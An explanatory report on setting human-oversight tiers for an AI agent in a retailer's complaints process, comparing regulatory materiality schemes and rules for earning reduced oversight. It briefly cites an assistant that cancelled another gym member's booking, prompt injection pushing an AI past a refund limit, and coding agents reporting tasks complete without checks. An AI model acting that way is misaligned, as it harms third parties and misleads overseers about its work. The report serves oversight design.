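All these arrangements depend on the AI being unable to take actions outside its tier. If the retailer sets a $100 refund limit only in the AI's instructions, and the payment system accepts any amount, a misreading or a prompt injection could cause the AI to exceed the limit.

SC Media's *The API was built for applications*, a commentary on AI agents in finance, describes a small example of this in Melbourne. A man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and the assistant cancelled the place of the person ahead of him. The gym presumably never meant to allow this, but its booking system didn't check whether a member was entitled to cancel another member's place. The man moved from fourth to third, and the assistant could not undo the cancellation.

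For the retailer, enforcement means that the payment system itself rejects a refund above $100, a second refund on the same order, or any refund without a valid approval. The AI's login should lack permission for anything it never needs to do, such as changing a customer's bank details. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a policy that specifies read-only access when the agent's login can also write. A company can find such conflicts by comparing its documents with its settings, then confirm them by attempting the forbidden action in a test.

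An action can be wrong even if the software permits it. The consultancy Bain notes that an agent can cause catastrophic harm while staying within its legitimate permissions, and recommends that the platform also limit spending, running time and the length of tool sequences. These limits wouldn't stop a reply that misstates the returns policy, so the retailer still needs either a person to check replies or a much narrower set of replies that the AI can send.

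### The complaints process with a tier for each action

On the first day, with the software limits above in place, the retailer could start as follows.

| Step | Starting tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Read the ticket and order history | After-the-fact sampling | Reading changes nothing, and the AI can open only the complaining customer's records. Auditors check a sample of the access logs. |
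| (b) Write the case note | Exception review | Staff can correct a note, but later steps and colleagues may rely on it. A reviewer sees any note that conflicts with the order or delivery records. |
| (c) Draft the reply | After-the-fact sampling | A draft has no effect until the retailer sends it, and step (d) has its own check. |
| (d) Send the reply | Pre-approval | The customer may act on a wrong statement before the retailer can correct it. |
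| (e) Issue a refund of up to $100 | Pre-approval | The retailer may not get the money back. The reviewer approves an exact amount, order and account, and cumulative caps apply as well. |
| (f) Update the help article | Pre-approval for publication | The AI can save a proposed edit freely, but a published one reaches the public through the chatbot and can mislead many customers at once. |

As with the exemptions under a single tier, staff get their case notes straight away, but reviewers still have to approve 1,000 replies a day. To reduce that number, the retailer would have to divide step (d) further. Suppose 400 of the complaints only ask where a parcel is. The AI could choose the template, and software could insert the carrier's latest status into a fixed sentence. A reviewer would see the case only if the tracking data were missing or the customer had written before. Reviewing the other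 600 replies would take 30 hours a day, plus time for the flagged cases, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000.

Setting a separate tier for each action creates extra work. Someone has to make sure that none of the "where is my parcel?" complaints also mentions an injury, and each tool the retailer connects later needs a class, a tier and another test of the whole chain.

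## Setting the tier by the consequences of error

The retailer could also set its tiers according to what would happen if the AI got a piece of work wrong. The AI's replies are all the same kind of action, and customers read every one. A reply that gives the wrong delivery day might make a customer waste an afternoon waiting at home, whereas one that says a cracked heater is safe to use could lead to a fire. A rule based on materiality would treat the two replies differently. It would also account for reliance, which is how far people act on an output without checking it themselves.

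### Audience as a stand-in for harm

People often set the oversight tier by whether customers see the AI's output, because anyone at the retailer can check that in a minute, while estimating the harm from an error takes judgement. This test can set the tier too high or too low. A mistake in a thank-you e-mail does little harm, even though customers see it. A wrong refund-abuse rating, which customers never see, could deny an honest customer every refund for years.

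ASIFMA (2026), a trade body for about 150 banks, asset managers and other financial firms in Asia, argued to MAS, Singapore's central bank, that the difference between internal and client-facing tools should inform a risk assessment but not automatically determine it. In its view, a simple model that materially affects clients may be high-risk and a complex internal tool low-risk, because risk depends on how a firm uses a system, how much the firm relies on it and what would happen if the system failed.

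ASIFMA still partly relies on the audience test. In the same letter, it asks for lighter scrutiny of internal or low-impact tools than of client-facing ones, citing IT helpdesk bots and contract review tools as lower-risk examples. But a contract review tool that overlooks an unlimited liability clause could cost a bank far more than a chatbot that misstates a branch's opening hours. ASIFMA's members would also have less paperwork if regulators presumed internal tools to be harmless, so its examples are less persuasive than its principle.

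### Singapore's guidelines for financial firms

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions in Singapore and all forms of AI. A firm has to find out where it uses AI, keep an inventory of those uses, assess the risk of each, and apply controls in proportion to that risk. It remains accountable even if another company built the AI.

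In its November 2025 statement on the consultation draft, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) named impact, complexity and reliance as the dimensions of a materiality assessment. Roughly, impact is the harm a failure could do, complexity is how intricate the technology is, and reliance is how much weight the firm puts on the output. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a summary of the draft, explains that firms would assess materiality twice, once before applying any controls (inherent materiality) and once afterwards (residual materiality).

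Rating both inherent and residual materiality would help the retailer. Without controls, step (e) could pay $100 on each of 1,000 complaints, so its inherent materiality is fairly high. A reviewer and a daily cap make the residual materiality much lower. Japan's single rating doesn't separate the two. If the retailer keeps the inherent rating on file, a manager who proposes removing the reviewer can see what the reviewer was there to prevent.

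The factors in the final guidelines include the potential consequences of poor performance and the autonomy a firm gives the system, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. Basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential or client information, are enough where poor performance is unlikely to materially harm the company, its customers or other stakeholders. MAS's examples of such uses are drafting and proofreading e-mails, summarising internal meeting notes, and designing marketing materials. AI for credit decisions, insurance underwriting and other activities that greatly affect customers needs closer scrutiny and robust controls.

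Customers see marketing designs, but MAS doesn't call for more control over posters and leaflets than over meeting notes, so it isn't sorting by audience. Presumably this is because an ugly poster costs the bank a little money and the customer nothing, and because someone at the bank normally looks at a poster before printing it. A credit decision can leave a person without a home loan, even if the applicant never sees the model's output.

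However, the examples can't replace the test. A leaflet that promises a 5% savings rate when the real rate is 3% is also marketing material, and customers might move their money because of it. An e-mail might confirm a lunch or reject an insurance claim, so a firm that put every e-mail under basic policies because "drafting e-mails" was on the list would again be sorting by label instead of by the consequences of error.

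MAS is introducing the guidelines in two phases. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* describes what each phase covers. The 2027 phase covers the duties of boards and senior managers, and identifying AI and assessing its materiality. The 2028 phase adds controls over the whole life of a system, including human oversight, testing and data management, and the staff and technology to carry them out. A bank may therefore have a rating for every AI use a year before MAS expects its human oversight to match those ratings. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents, the systems most like the retailer's.

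Most ASIFMA members objected to making complexity, one of the draft's dimensions, a main factor in the rating, because it changes as the technology develops and doesn't reliably predict harm. They added that complexity can't help a firm tell AI agents apart if every agent counts as complex. The retailer would have the same difficulty, since one model carries out all six of its steps and would probably get the same complexity score for each. Complexity may still be a good reason to test a system more thoroughly, because it is harder to predict where a complicated system will fail.

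### Materiality in US bank guidance

US regulators keep complexity out of their definition of materiality. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter of 17 April known as SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011 on the models that banks use for such purposes as estimating losses. The attached text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines materiality by two things:

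- Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio that the model covers.
- Purpose is a matter of judgement about what the model is for. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risk generally count as riskier than others.

Complexity raises a model's inherent risk, which the guidance treats separately from materiality. If a bank uses the same formula to predict defaults on $20 million of boat loans and $20 billion of mortgages, the two uses carry about the same inherent risk. The mortgage model is far more material, though, because it covers a thousand times as much lending.

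This definition covers the bank's own losses better than its customers'. If a model wrongly turns down an applicant for a small loan, the bank's exposure hardly changes, but the applicant may lose a car and the job that depended on it. Singapore's test for basic policies mentions customers and other stakeholders as well as the company, so it would suit the retailer better.

The US definition also doesn't cover a process like the retailer's, even in a bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is one of the three agencies behind the guidance, and its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it won't criticise a bank for not complying.

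The OCC addressed the excluded systems in November 2026, in a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and covers its use in areas such as credit, payments and customer service. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the factors that examiners may consider, including the consequences of an action, whether someone can reverse it, the system's autonomy and permissions, and the sensitivity of its data. In one of the OCC's examples, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

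The framework has four illustrative tiers but no scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier. The lowest is for low-risk tools that people fully control and that expose no sensitive data. The highest is for critical uses in which a partly or fully autonomous system has a high impact on consumers or the bank's finances. Human control is therefore part of what places a tool in the lowest tier, much as human checking lowers a rating in Japan. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the framework's language is mostly permissive, with many uses of "may" and "could". Two examiners could reasonably reach different views of the same system.

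### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government uses a numerical score to rate the consequences of automated decisions. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using an automated system for administrative decisions, which are those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive also covers systems that only assist an official's judgement.

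Officials answer about a hundred questions on the project, data, algorithm and decision, including how long any harm would last and how easily someone could reverse it. Their answers carry points, and the total as a share of the maximum determines the impact level.

| Level | Score | Likely effect of the decision | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system may decide without a person's direct involvement |
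| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | As for Level I |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | People intervene at set points and make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | As for Level III |

Departments also earn points for mitigation, such as consulting experts and checking the data for bias. If they earn at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the assessment takes 15% off the impact score. A system with a raw score of 58% would then fall from Level III to Level II, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision. These measures may well make mistakes less common, but they don't make a mistaken decision easier to reverse.

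At first, Canada's directive covered only services to people and businesses outside government. Since 2023 it has covered internal services too, so a department needs an assessment for a system that helps decide which employees to promote. A system now needs an assessment if it helps make a decision about someone, whether that person is inside or outside government. Canada then considers how much the decision matters.

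A private retailer doesn't have to follow the directive, but it can use its scale. A wrong decision on a refund of up to $100 has a small effect, and the retailer can pay later if it refused by mistake. Such a decision would probably be Level I or II, where the AI could decide alone. Canada's rule would not require the pre-approval that step (e) received under the other two approaches. It also wouldn't help the retailer choose between exception review and after-the-fact sampling, because Levels I and II have the same requirement for human involvement in the decision.

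### Preparatory work and scores that others follow

Reliance is harder to rate than harm because it depends on what people do with an output later. The EU's AI Act (2024) deals with it through an exemption. The Act lists uses that count as high-risk, such as credit scoring, recruitment and the evaluation of workers, and attaches duties to them, including human oversight. A listed system can escape the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. To qualify, it must do at least one of the following:

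- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a task that prepares for an assessment, such as indexing, searching or translating files.

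A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or performance at work.

The retailer's refunds are not on the Act's list, so the process would not be high-risk merely because it communicates with customers and pays them money. An AI system that evaluated the retailer's packers from the case notes would fall into a listed category, even though no customer would see its output, and it couldn't use the exemption because it profiles the packers. At least for this company, the Act's classification test gives almost the opposite results from a test based on audience.

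Calling an AI's work "preparatory" can be misleading if people nearly always follow it. The EU's Court of Justice considered such a case in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided on 7 December 2023 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay. After SCHUFA supplied negative information about a person the court called OQ, a lender refused OQ a loan. When OQ asked for details, SCHUFA disclosed the score and how it worked in general, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

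The court rejected this division of labour and held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Under a narrower reading, the lender couldn't have explained the score to OQ, and SCHUFA could have said that it had decided nothing. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects, so the ruling extends those restrictions to some scores that a person at another company later uses.

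The retailer's refund-abuse rating works in much the same way. Suppose the AI rates 1,000 customers and wrongly marks 30 as likely abusers. If reviewers refuse 90% of requests from these customers, 27 honest people lose their refunds. If reviewers look at the evidence again and refuse only 20%, six people do. The AI makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, but the harm is more than four times as large when reviewers rely heavily on its rating.

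Refusing one $60 refund probably wouldn't be significant enough for the GDPR's rule to apply, but a mark that blocked a customer from all refunds might come closer. Even where the law doesn't apply, the court's reasoning is useful for scoring. The retailer shouldn't give the rating a low reliance score just because a reviewer's name is on the refusal. On the first day, the retailer has no figures on how often reviewers disagree with the AI, so it would be safer to assume that they will usually follow the AI.

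### Whether assessors agree

A materiality score is of little use if two competent people give the same work very different scores. ASIFMA's letter to MAS suggests that even banks with large risk departments are unsure what counts as material. ASIFMA asked what "materially dependent" meant and requested examples of a material AI risk, but it also warned against definitions and thresholds that would stop firms from using their own judgement. Firms will probably disagree more if MAS leaves more to their judgement.

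In 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems that companies use. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but couldn't settle the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The final Act has different wording, and the study measured doubt within one organisation, not disagreement between several. Still, 40% is a lot of doubt for specialists to have about a rule that determines a company's legal duties.

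US federal agencies have an official way to resolve such doubts. Under instructions the White House budget office issued in 2025, agencies presume that certain listed uses are high-impact, but can determine that a particular system is not. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, among other effects, so the test depends partly on how much the agency relies on the output. Many findings that a system is not high-impact may be correct, since a list can't describe every system accurately. But the agency that wants to use the system makes the finding itself, and can avoid extra safeguards that way. An inventory can show how often agencies overturn the presumption, but not how often an outsider would have agreed.

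Computer security offers a more direct measure. Analysts rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard set of questions about how an attacker could use a flaw and what damage would follow. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered some of the questions inconsistently, even for common types of flaw. In a follow-up, 59 participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed their severity ratings. CVSS has published definitions and has been used for years, so a retailer that invents its own scale is unlikely to get more consistent ratings from its managers at first.

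The retailer can measure agreement before it relies on the scores. Suppose a manager in customer relations and another in finance separately rate 20 pieces of work, and each puts 14 in a lighter tier and six in a stricter one. They agree on 16, or 80%, which looks good. However, if each had distributed those ratings at random, they would still have agreed on 58% of the items, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

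(0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

The managers reached only about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. They should discuss the four items on which they disagreed, write down why they chose each item's tier, and use the stricter tier where they still can't agree.

### Scoring the complaints process

The following scale is invented, but it uses the factors that recur in the official schemes. The retailer scores each piece of work from one to three on each of harm, difficulty of reversal, and reliance.

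| Points | Harm from a plausible error | Reversing it | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inconvenience, or a loss of up to $100 | Easy | People check the facts before they act |
| 2 | A larger loss, a lasting disadvantage, or small losses for many people | Possible in part, or with effort | People usually follow the output |
| 3 | Injury or serious hardship | Practically impossible | The output takes effect, or people act on it, without a check |

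A process that totals three to five points gets after-the-fact sampling, one with six or seven gets exception review, and one with eight or nine gets pre-approval. Two mild scores can keep the total low even when the potential harm is severe, so any process with three points for harm goes to pre-approval regardless of its total.

The retailer should count its software limits when it scores, because they stay in place whichever tier it chooses. It should leave out human checks, because the score is supposed to determine them. It also has to divide step (d) by subject, since a mistake in a reply about a parcel has different consequences from a mistake in a reply about an injury.

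| Work | Harm | Reversal | Reliance | Total | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket and order history | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Sampling |
| Rate the customer for refund abuse | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | Exception review |
| Write the case note | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | Exception review |
| Draft a reply, without sending it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Sampling |
| Send a reply about a parcel's location | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Sampling |
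| Send a reply about policy or money | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | Exception review |
| Send a reply about injury or product safety | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | Pre-approval |
| Issue a refund of up to $100 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | Exception review |
| Publish a change to the help article | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | Pre-approval |

Policy replies get two points for harm because a customer might spend several hundred dollars relying on a wrong one, as Moffatt did. The help article gets three points for reversal because the retailer can correct the text but may not be able to find everyone who has already acted on it.

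This arrangement needs far less staff time. Suppose that each day, besides the 400 complaints that only ask where a parcel is, 30 mention an injury or a safety problem and 570 concern policy or money. Reviewers would approve all 30 safety replies and see about 29 flagged policy replies, while auditors would sample eight parcel replies. These 67 cases would take a little under three and a half hours, compared with 50 hours if a person approved every reply.

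The saving depends heavily on the reversal score for policy replies. If the finance manager set it at three, arguing that a customer can't return a non-refundable hotel booking, the total would rise to eight and every policy reply would need pre-approval. Reviewers would have another 541 replies to read each day, which would take 27 hours. People often disagree by one point on a three-point scale, so the retailer should settle this score with particular care.

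### The three rules compared

The next table compares these results with the tiers the retailer would get if it set the tier by its most exposed step or tiered each action separately. "Exempt" marks steps for which the retailer could justify a written exemption under a single tier.

| Work | One tier for the process | A tier for each action | Consequences of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket and order history | Pre-approval, exempt | Sampling | Sampling |
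| Rate the customer for refund abuse | Pre-approval | Sampling | Exception review |
| Write the case note | Pre-approval, but the AI may save it at once | Exception review | Exception review |
| Draft a reply | Pre-approval, exempt | Sampling | Sampling |
| Reply about a parcel's location | Pre-approval | Pre-approval, or exception review with a fixed template | Sampling |
| Reply about policy or money | Pre-approval | Pre-approval | Exception review |
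| Reply about injury or product safety | Pre-approval | Pre-approval | Pre-approval |
| Issue a refund of up to $100 | Pre-approval | Pre-approval | Exception review |
| Publish a change to the help article | Pre-approval | Pre-approval | Pre-approval |

For reading and drafting, the three rules differ mostly in paperwork. The AI can do both without waiting under all three, but under a single tier someone has to write the exemption first. Staff can also use case notes immediately under all three rules, but a reviewer eventually looks at every note under a single tier and only at the doubtful ones under the other two.

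The consequences rule is stricter than the action rule only for the refund-abuse rating. Under the action rule, the rating gets light oversight because it is an internal analysis or recommendation that the retailer can easily change. A wrong rating can still lead to repeated refusals, and the customer has no reason to suspect that the rating exists. Using a single tier for the whole process gives the rating the strictest oversight, but only because the same process sends replies.

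The three approaches treat parcel replies differently. Under a single tier, a reviewer checks them because customers read them. Under the action rule, a reviewer also checks them unless software restricts what the AI can write. The consequences rule allows the AI to use its own words, since a wrong delivery date usually does little harm. But if the parcel contains a small fridge for storing insulin, a wrong answer might leave the customer without usable medicine. The retailer would need a flag for medical products, and someone would have to think of it in advance.

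The rules differ on whether irreversibility is enough to require approval for a refund. Under the action rule it is, because refunds are movements of funds, which the rule treats as irreversible whatever the amount. The consequences rule also gives refunds the maximum score for irreversibility, but it takes into account that the retailer bears the loss, which is at most $100 per mistake. The result would change if the retailer scored a full day of faulty refunds instead of a single one. The possible loss would then be $12,000 under the daily cap, which would raise harm to two points and move refunds to pre-approval. A cautious retailer might prefer to score the day, since a fault in the AI could easily repeat itself.

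Replies about policy or money affect the cost of the process most, because there are 570 of them a day. The other two rules require a person to approve each one, since the customer may act on it and the retailer may be held responsible for it. Under the consequences rule, a few customers will receive wrong answers, and the retailer relies on flags to find the worst cases and on compensation to repair much of the damage. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many of the 570 replies are wrong and how many of the wrong ones raise a flag. A materiality score includes neither figure, and the retailer doesn't know them on the first day.

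## The case for lowering oversight on a track record

After three months, the retailer has results from about 90,000 complaints. If the results are good, one reason for keeping replies and refunds in pre-approval no longer holds, and the retailer could promote some of the AI's work to exception review or sampling. Supporters of earned promotion argue that an AI should get more freedom on a kind of work only after doing that work well, and should lose that freedom if its results get worse.

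A company that never changes its oversight tiers keeps paying people to check work that may no longer need checking. When there is no rule for changing tiers, reviewers may lower oversight informally by approving cases they haven't read. A formal decision to lower oversight requires at least some evidence, and someone has to sign off on it.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review prevents harm only if the AI has made an error, the reviewer notices it, and the error would have mattered. It pays for itself when

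error rate × catch rate × harm per error > cost of the review

Suppose 0.5% of the AI's replies are wrong (the error rate) and reviewers notice and correct 90% of those (the catch rate). If a wrong reply does $40 of harm on average, each review saves 0.005 × 0.9 × $40 = $0.18. If it does $5,000 of harm, each review saves $22.50. At a wage of $20 an hour, a three-minute check costs $1. Checking the $40 replies would therefore cost the retailer over five times what it saves, but the retailer should keep checking the $5,000 ones.

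A track record matters here because it changes the retailer's estimate of the error rate. If 4% of the $40 replies were wrong at launch, each review saved $1.44 on average and was worth paying for. If the error rate has since fallen to 0.5%, review is no longer worth the money, although a wrong reply does as much harm as before and a materiality score would be the same.

The retailer also keeps some of the benefit when it moves to exception review. Out of 1,000 such replies, five are wrong, and pre-approval catches 4.5 of them on average. If half the wrong replies raise a flag, exception review catches 2.25. The retailer then saves 47.5 hours of checking, worth $950, and its customers suffer an extra $90 of harm.

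The harm figure in these sums has to count what customers lose, or the retailer will stop checking too soon. An average harm of $40 can include a few replies that do thousands of dollars of damage, so injury complaints need their own calculation. If the retailer stops checking altogether, it can no longer measure the error rate, so even a review that catches nothing has some value.

The catch rate may be far below 90%. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. At that rate, reviewing a $40 reply would save less than three cents, and reviewing a $5,000 reply would save $3.40. Anthropic used the result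 to argue for replacing most of these requests with an automated check in its own product, and approving commands is different from reading replies. Still, a retailer that assumes a 90% catch rate without measuring it could be overestimating the value of its reviewers several times over.

Oversight can also be the largest running cost. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB cites figures from the consultancy McKinsey for a banking customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, while tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, made up 20 to 25%. By those figures, halving the oversight would cut variable costs by over a third, while halving the price of tokens would cut them by at most an eighth. However, Pan doesn't name the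 McKinsey publication or explain the calculation. He also accepts that a bank may need to keep a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene there.

### A promotion rule in four conditions

Weber and Taneja, who both work at the company Pheo, set out one of the more exact promotion rules in *The Digital Apprentice* (2026). Each of the AI's skills has its own level. The AI first observes people at work, then writes drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews every draft. At the next level, L1, a person approves each output before it has any outside effect. At L2, the AI acts alone and a person steps in only for exceptions. Moving from L1 to L2 is therefore close to moving from pre-approval to exception review.

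The evidence comes in windows, which are batches of consecutive outputs for one skill. The main measure is the correction rate:

correction rate = outputs that needed a human correction ÷ all outputs in the window

The AI can move up a level when it meets all of these conditions:

- **Net improvement:** the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- **Low residual correction:** the correction rate is at or below a fixed limit.
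- **Quality score:** if the company has a validated way to score quality, a set share of the outputs reach a minimum score.
- **Authorisation:** a person has explicitly approved the promotion, and the system has recorded the approval.

In symbols, with ρ for the correction rate and W for a window, the skill moves up if and only if

ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃), and ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ_corr, and the share of outputs with Q(x) ≥ τ is at least p, and H = 1

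τ_corr is the limit on corrections, Q(x) is an output's quality score, τ is the minimum score, p is the share of outputs that must reach it, and H is 1 once someone has authorised the promotion. If the company has no quality scorer, it skips the quality condition.

Suppose the retailer applies the rule to its 400 daily replies about parcels, using windows of 2,000 replies (five days). Reviewers correct 6% of replies in the first window, then 3.5%, 2.5% and 1.8% in the next three. The latest rate is lower than the rate three windows earlier, so the AI has improved. Whether 1.8% is low enough depends on the limit, which Weber and Taneja don't specify.

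The cost formula can supply a break-even correction rate. If every correction fixes a real error, the correction rate equals the error rate times the catch rate, so a review saves an average of the correction rate times the harm. With a $1 review and $40 of harm, the break-even rate is $1 ÷ $40 = 2.5%. The parcel replies are now below it. For replies with $5,000 of harm, the break-even rate would be 0.02%, or one correction in 5,000 replies. A low correction rate can mislead, because the rate also falls when reviewers stop looking for errors. Weber and Taneja recognise this problem and recommend periodic checks with seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong items placed among real ones by the company.

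Practitioners sometimes use a single threshold for everything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an article by Bala Priya C that suggests reducing oversight of a type of action once people approve about 95% of its proposals without changes. Irreversible actions and those with wide effects always need human approval. The guide notes that the 95% is "stated, not measured". This threshold would be too lenient for the retailer's $40 replies, because at a 5% correction rate each $1 review still saves $2 on average.

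A skill with no corrections in any window can never meet the improvement condition, because its rate cannot fall below zero. A skill with a steady correction rate of 1% would pass or fail mostly by luck. The condition also ignores the windows in between, so correction rates of 4%, 0.5%, 1% and 1.9% would pass with a 2.5% limit, although the rate has almost quadrupled since the second window. The retailer could instead require the rate to stay below the limit for four windows in a row, with no clear rise.

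The system automatically demotes a skill when its correction rate exceeds a second limit or when incoming requests differ too much from familiar ones. To regain its tier, the skill must meet all the conditions again and receive a new authorisation. But at L2 people review only exceptions, and the correction rate leaves out errors that nobody sees. The retailer would have to keep sampling ordinary replies after the promotion, or the demotion rule would have little evidence of errors.

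Weber and Taneja's pilot measured the quality of answers before any human check and did not test whether promotions under this rule are safe. One AI model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, and another scored the answers from 0 to 1. The mean score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system learned a professional's methods, fell to 0.930 when the topic changed, and returned to 0.957 when the system switched technique. The pilot did not follow a skill through a promotion and count the errors that reached people afterwards, and it reported no confidence intervals or significance tests.

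### Slow promotion and immediate demotion

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* instead describes a design that gives each agent a running score from 0 to 100, based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance count for 20% each; and efficiency counts for 15%. Every new agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in tests. AWS, which sells the services involved, gives no results from companies that have used the design.

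| Tier | Score range | What the agent may do | Score needed to enter from below |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only | None |
| T2: Supervised | 41–70 | Write as well, with a person approving high-risk actions | 46 |
| T3: Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies going to a person | 76 |
| T4: Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with an audit afterwards | 96 |

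An agent moves up only if its score stays at least five points above the new tier's floor for the whole window. It moves down as soon as its score falls to the floor, its safety score falls below a separate minimum, or the system detects a prompt injection.

The five-point gap keeps an agent from switching back and forth between tiers. Suppose the retailer's AI has a score that varies between 69 and 73. With a single threshold at 71, it would change tiers every few cases, and reviewers would never know which refunds were theirs to approve. Under AWS's rule, it drops to T2 at the first low score and stays there, because 73 is not enough to return. Engineers call this hysteresis. A thermostat works the same way when it turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20, so that the boiler doesn't keep starting and stopping. The agent must also hold the higher score for a whole window, so one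 lucky run isn't enough to move it back.

Another reason to demote faster than promote is that a late demotion can do more harm. If the retailer promotes its parcel replies a week late, it wastes 140 hours of staff time. If it demotes them a week late during a fault, up to 2,800 customers could get wrong answers. But demoting after every small mistake would bring back the switching, so Weber and Taneja base demotion on the rate of corrections instead of a single correction. The retailer could use a rate for ordinary mistakes and demote after one serious mistake, such as a payment to the wrong person.

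AWS's suggested weights need more caution than its tiers. An agent with perfect marks on everything except accuracy gets 75 points before accuracy is counted, so it needs only 84% accuracy to reach 96 and enter T4, where nobody checks its work in advance. At the retailer, that could mean 160 wrong replies a day. AWS sets a separate minimum for safety so that good results elsewhere can't offset a dangerous one, and a company could easily add another for accuracy.

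The score also covers the whole agent, so good replies about parcels could help reduce oversight of its refunds. Fifty actions is a short record for a busy process. The retailer's AI would complete them in little more than an hour, even if each complaint involved only one action. It would be safer to keep a separate score for each kind of work and to require a record covering a minimum number of weeks.

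Any rule for lowering oversight on a track record requires the company to decide what counts as a success. An AI can report that it has finished a task when nobody has confirmed that it did. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 sessions in which one developer worked with coding agents. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes that changed code ended without an independent check after the last change. The agents marked 322 tasks complete after editing code, and 186 of those had no such check between the edit and the claim.

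Khan and Kumar K S propose that a company grant more autonomy only on independent evidence. Agents could not build on each other's work, with people auditing only samples, until at least 95% of their completed tasks had such evidence. In the 45 sessions, 42% of completed tasks had it. Nobody has tested these requirements either, and the prototype can detect only that a check ran, not whether the code passed it. The retailer has better evidence for some steps. It can count a refund as correct when the payment system and the carrier's records support it, whatever the AI reported.

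### Who should authorise a promotion

Weber and Taneja require a person to authorise each promotion, but they don't require that person to be independent of the team that runs the AI. AWS doesn't mention an authoriser, so in its design the score alone seems to be enough.

The retailer's automation team would gain most from a promotion. Moving the parcel replies out of pre-approval would free up to 20 hours of checking a day, which the team could report as a saving. The same team probably decides what counts as a correction, when a window begins and which cases to exclude as unusual. Even an honest team can ask for promotion just after a good fortnight. A promotion should have the same separation of duties as a supplier payment, because customers bear much of the harm of a mistaken one.

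The automation team could prepare the evidence, and the head of customer relations, whose staff hear from customers after a wrong reply, could make the decision. For refunds, the head of finance should also agree. Whoever authorises the change should choose some of the cases to read instead of accepting the team's selection. The signed record should cover the action, the AI's configuration, the period, the correction rates, the new limits and a review date. Any reviewer on duty should be able to order a return to closer oversight without a signature.

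An independent authoriser may have the opposite bias. The head of customer relations takes the blame if a promotion goes wrong and gets little credit for the hours it saves, so refusing is always the easiest choice. The retailer can reduce this bias by requiring written reasons for refusals too, including what evidence would change the decision.

Some software lowers oversight without a separate decision to do so. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a prototype coding agent that records when its user approves, rejects or edits its proposals, and uses that history to decide how often to ask. The user saves time, supplies the evidence and in effect approves the lower oversight, often without noticing. This may be acceptable on a user's own project, where the user would suffer most from a mistake. At the retailer, a tired reviewer who approved everything for a week could lead such an agent to stop asking,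 and customers would bear the risk. Hedwig's developers have not yet run a controlled study with users.

### How quickly people relax oversight

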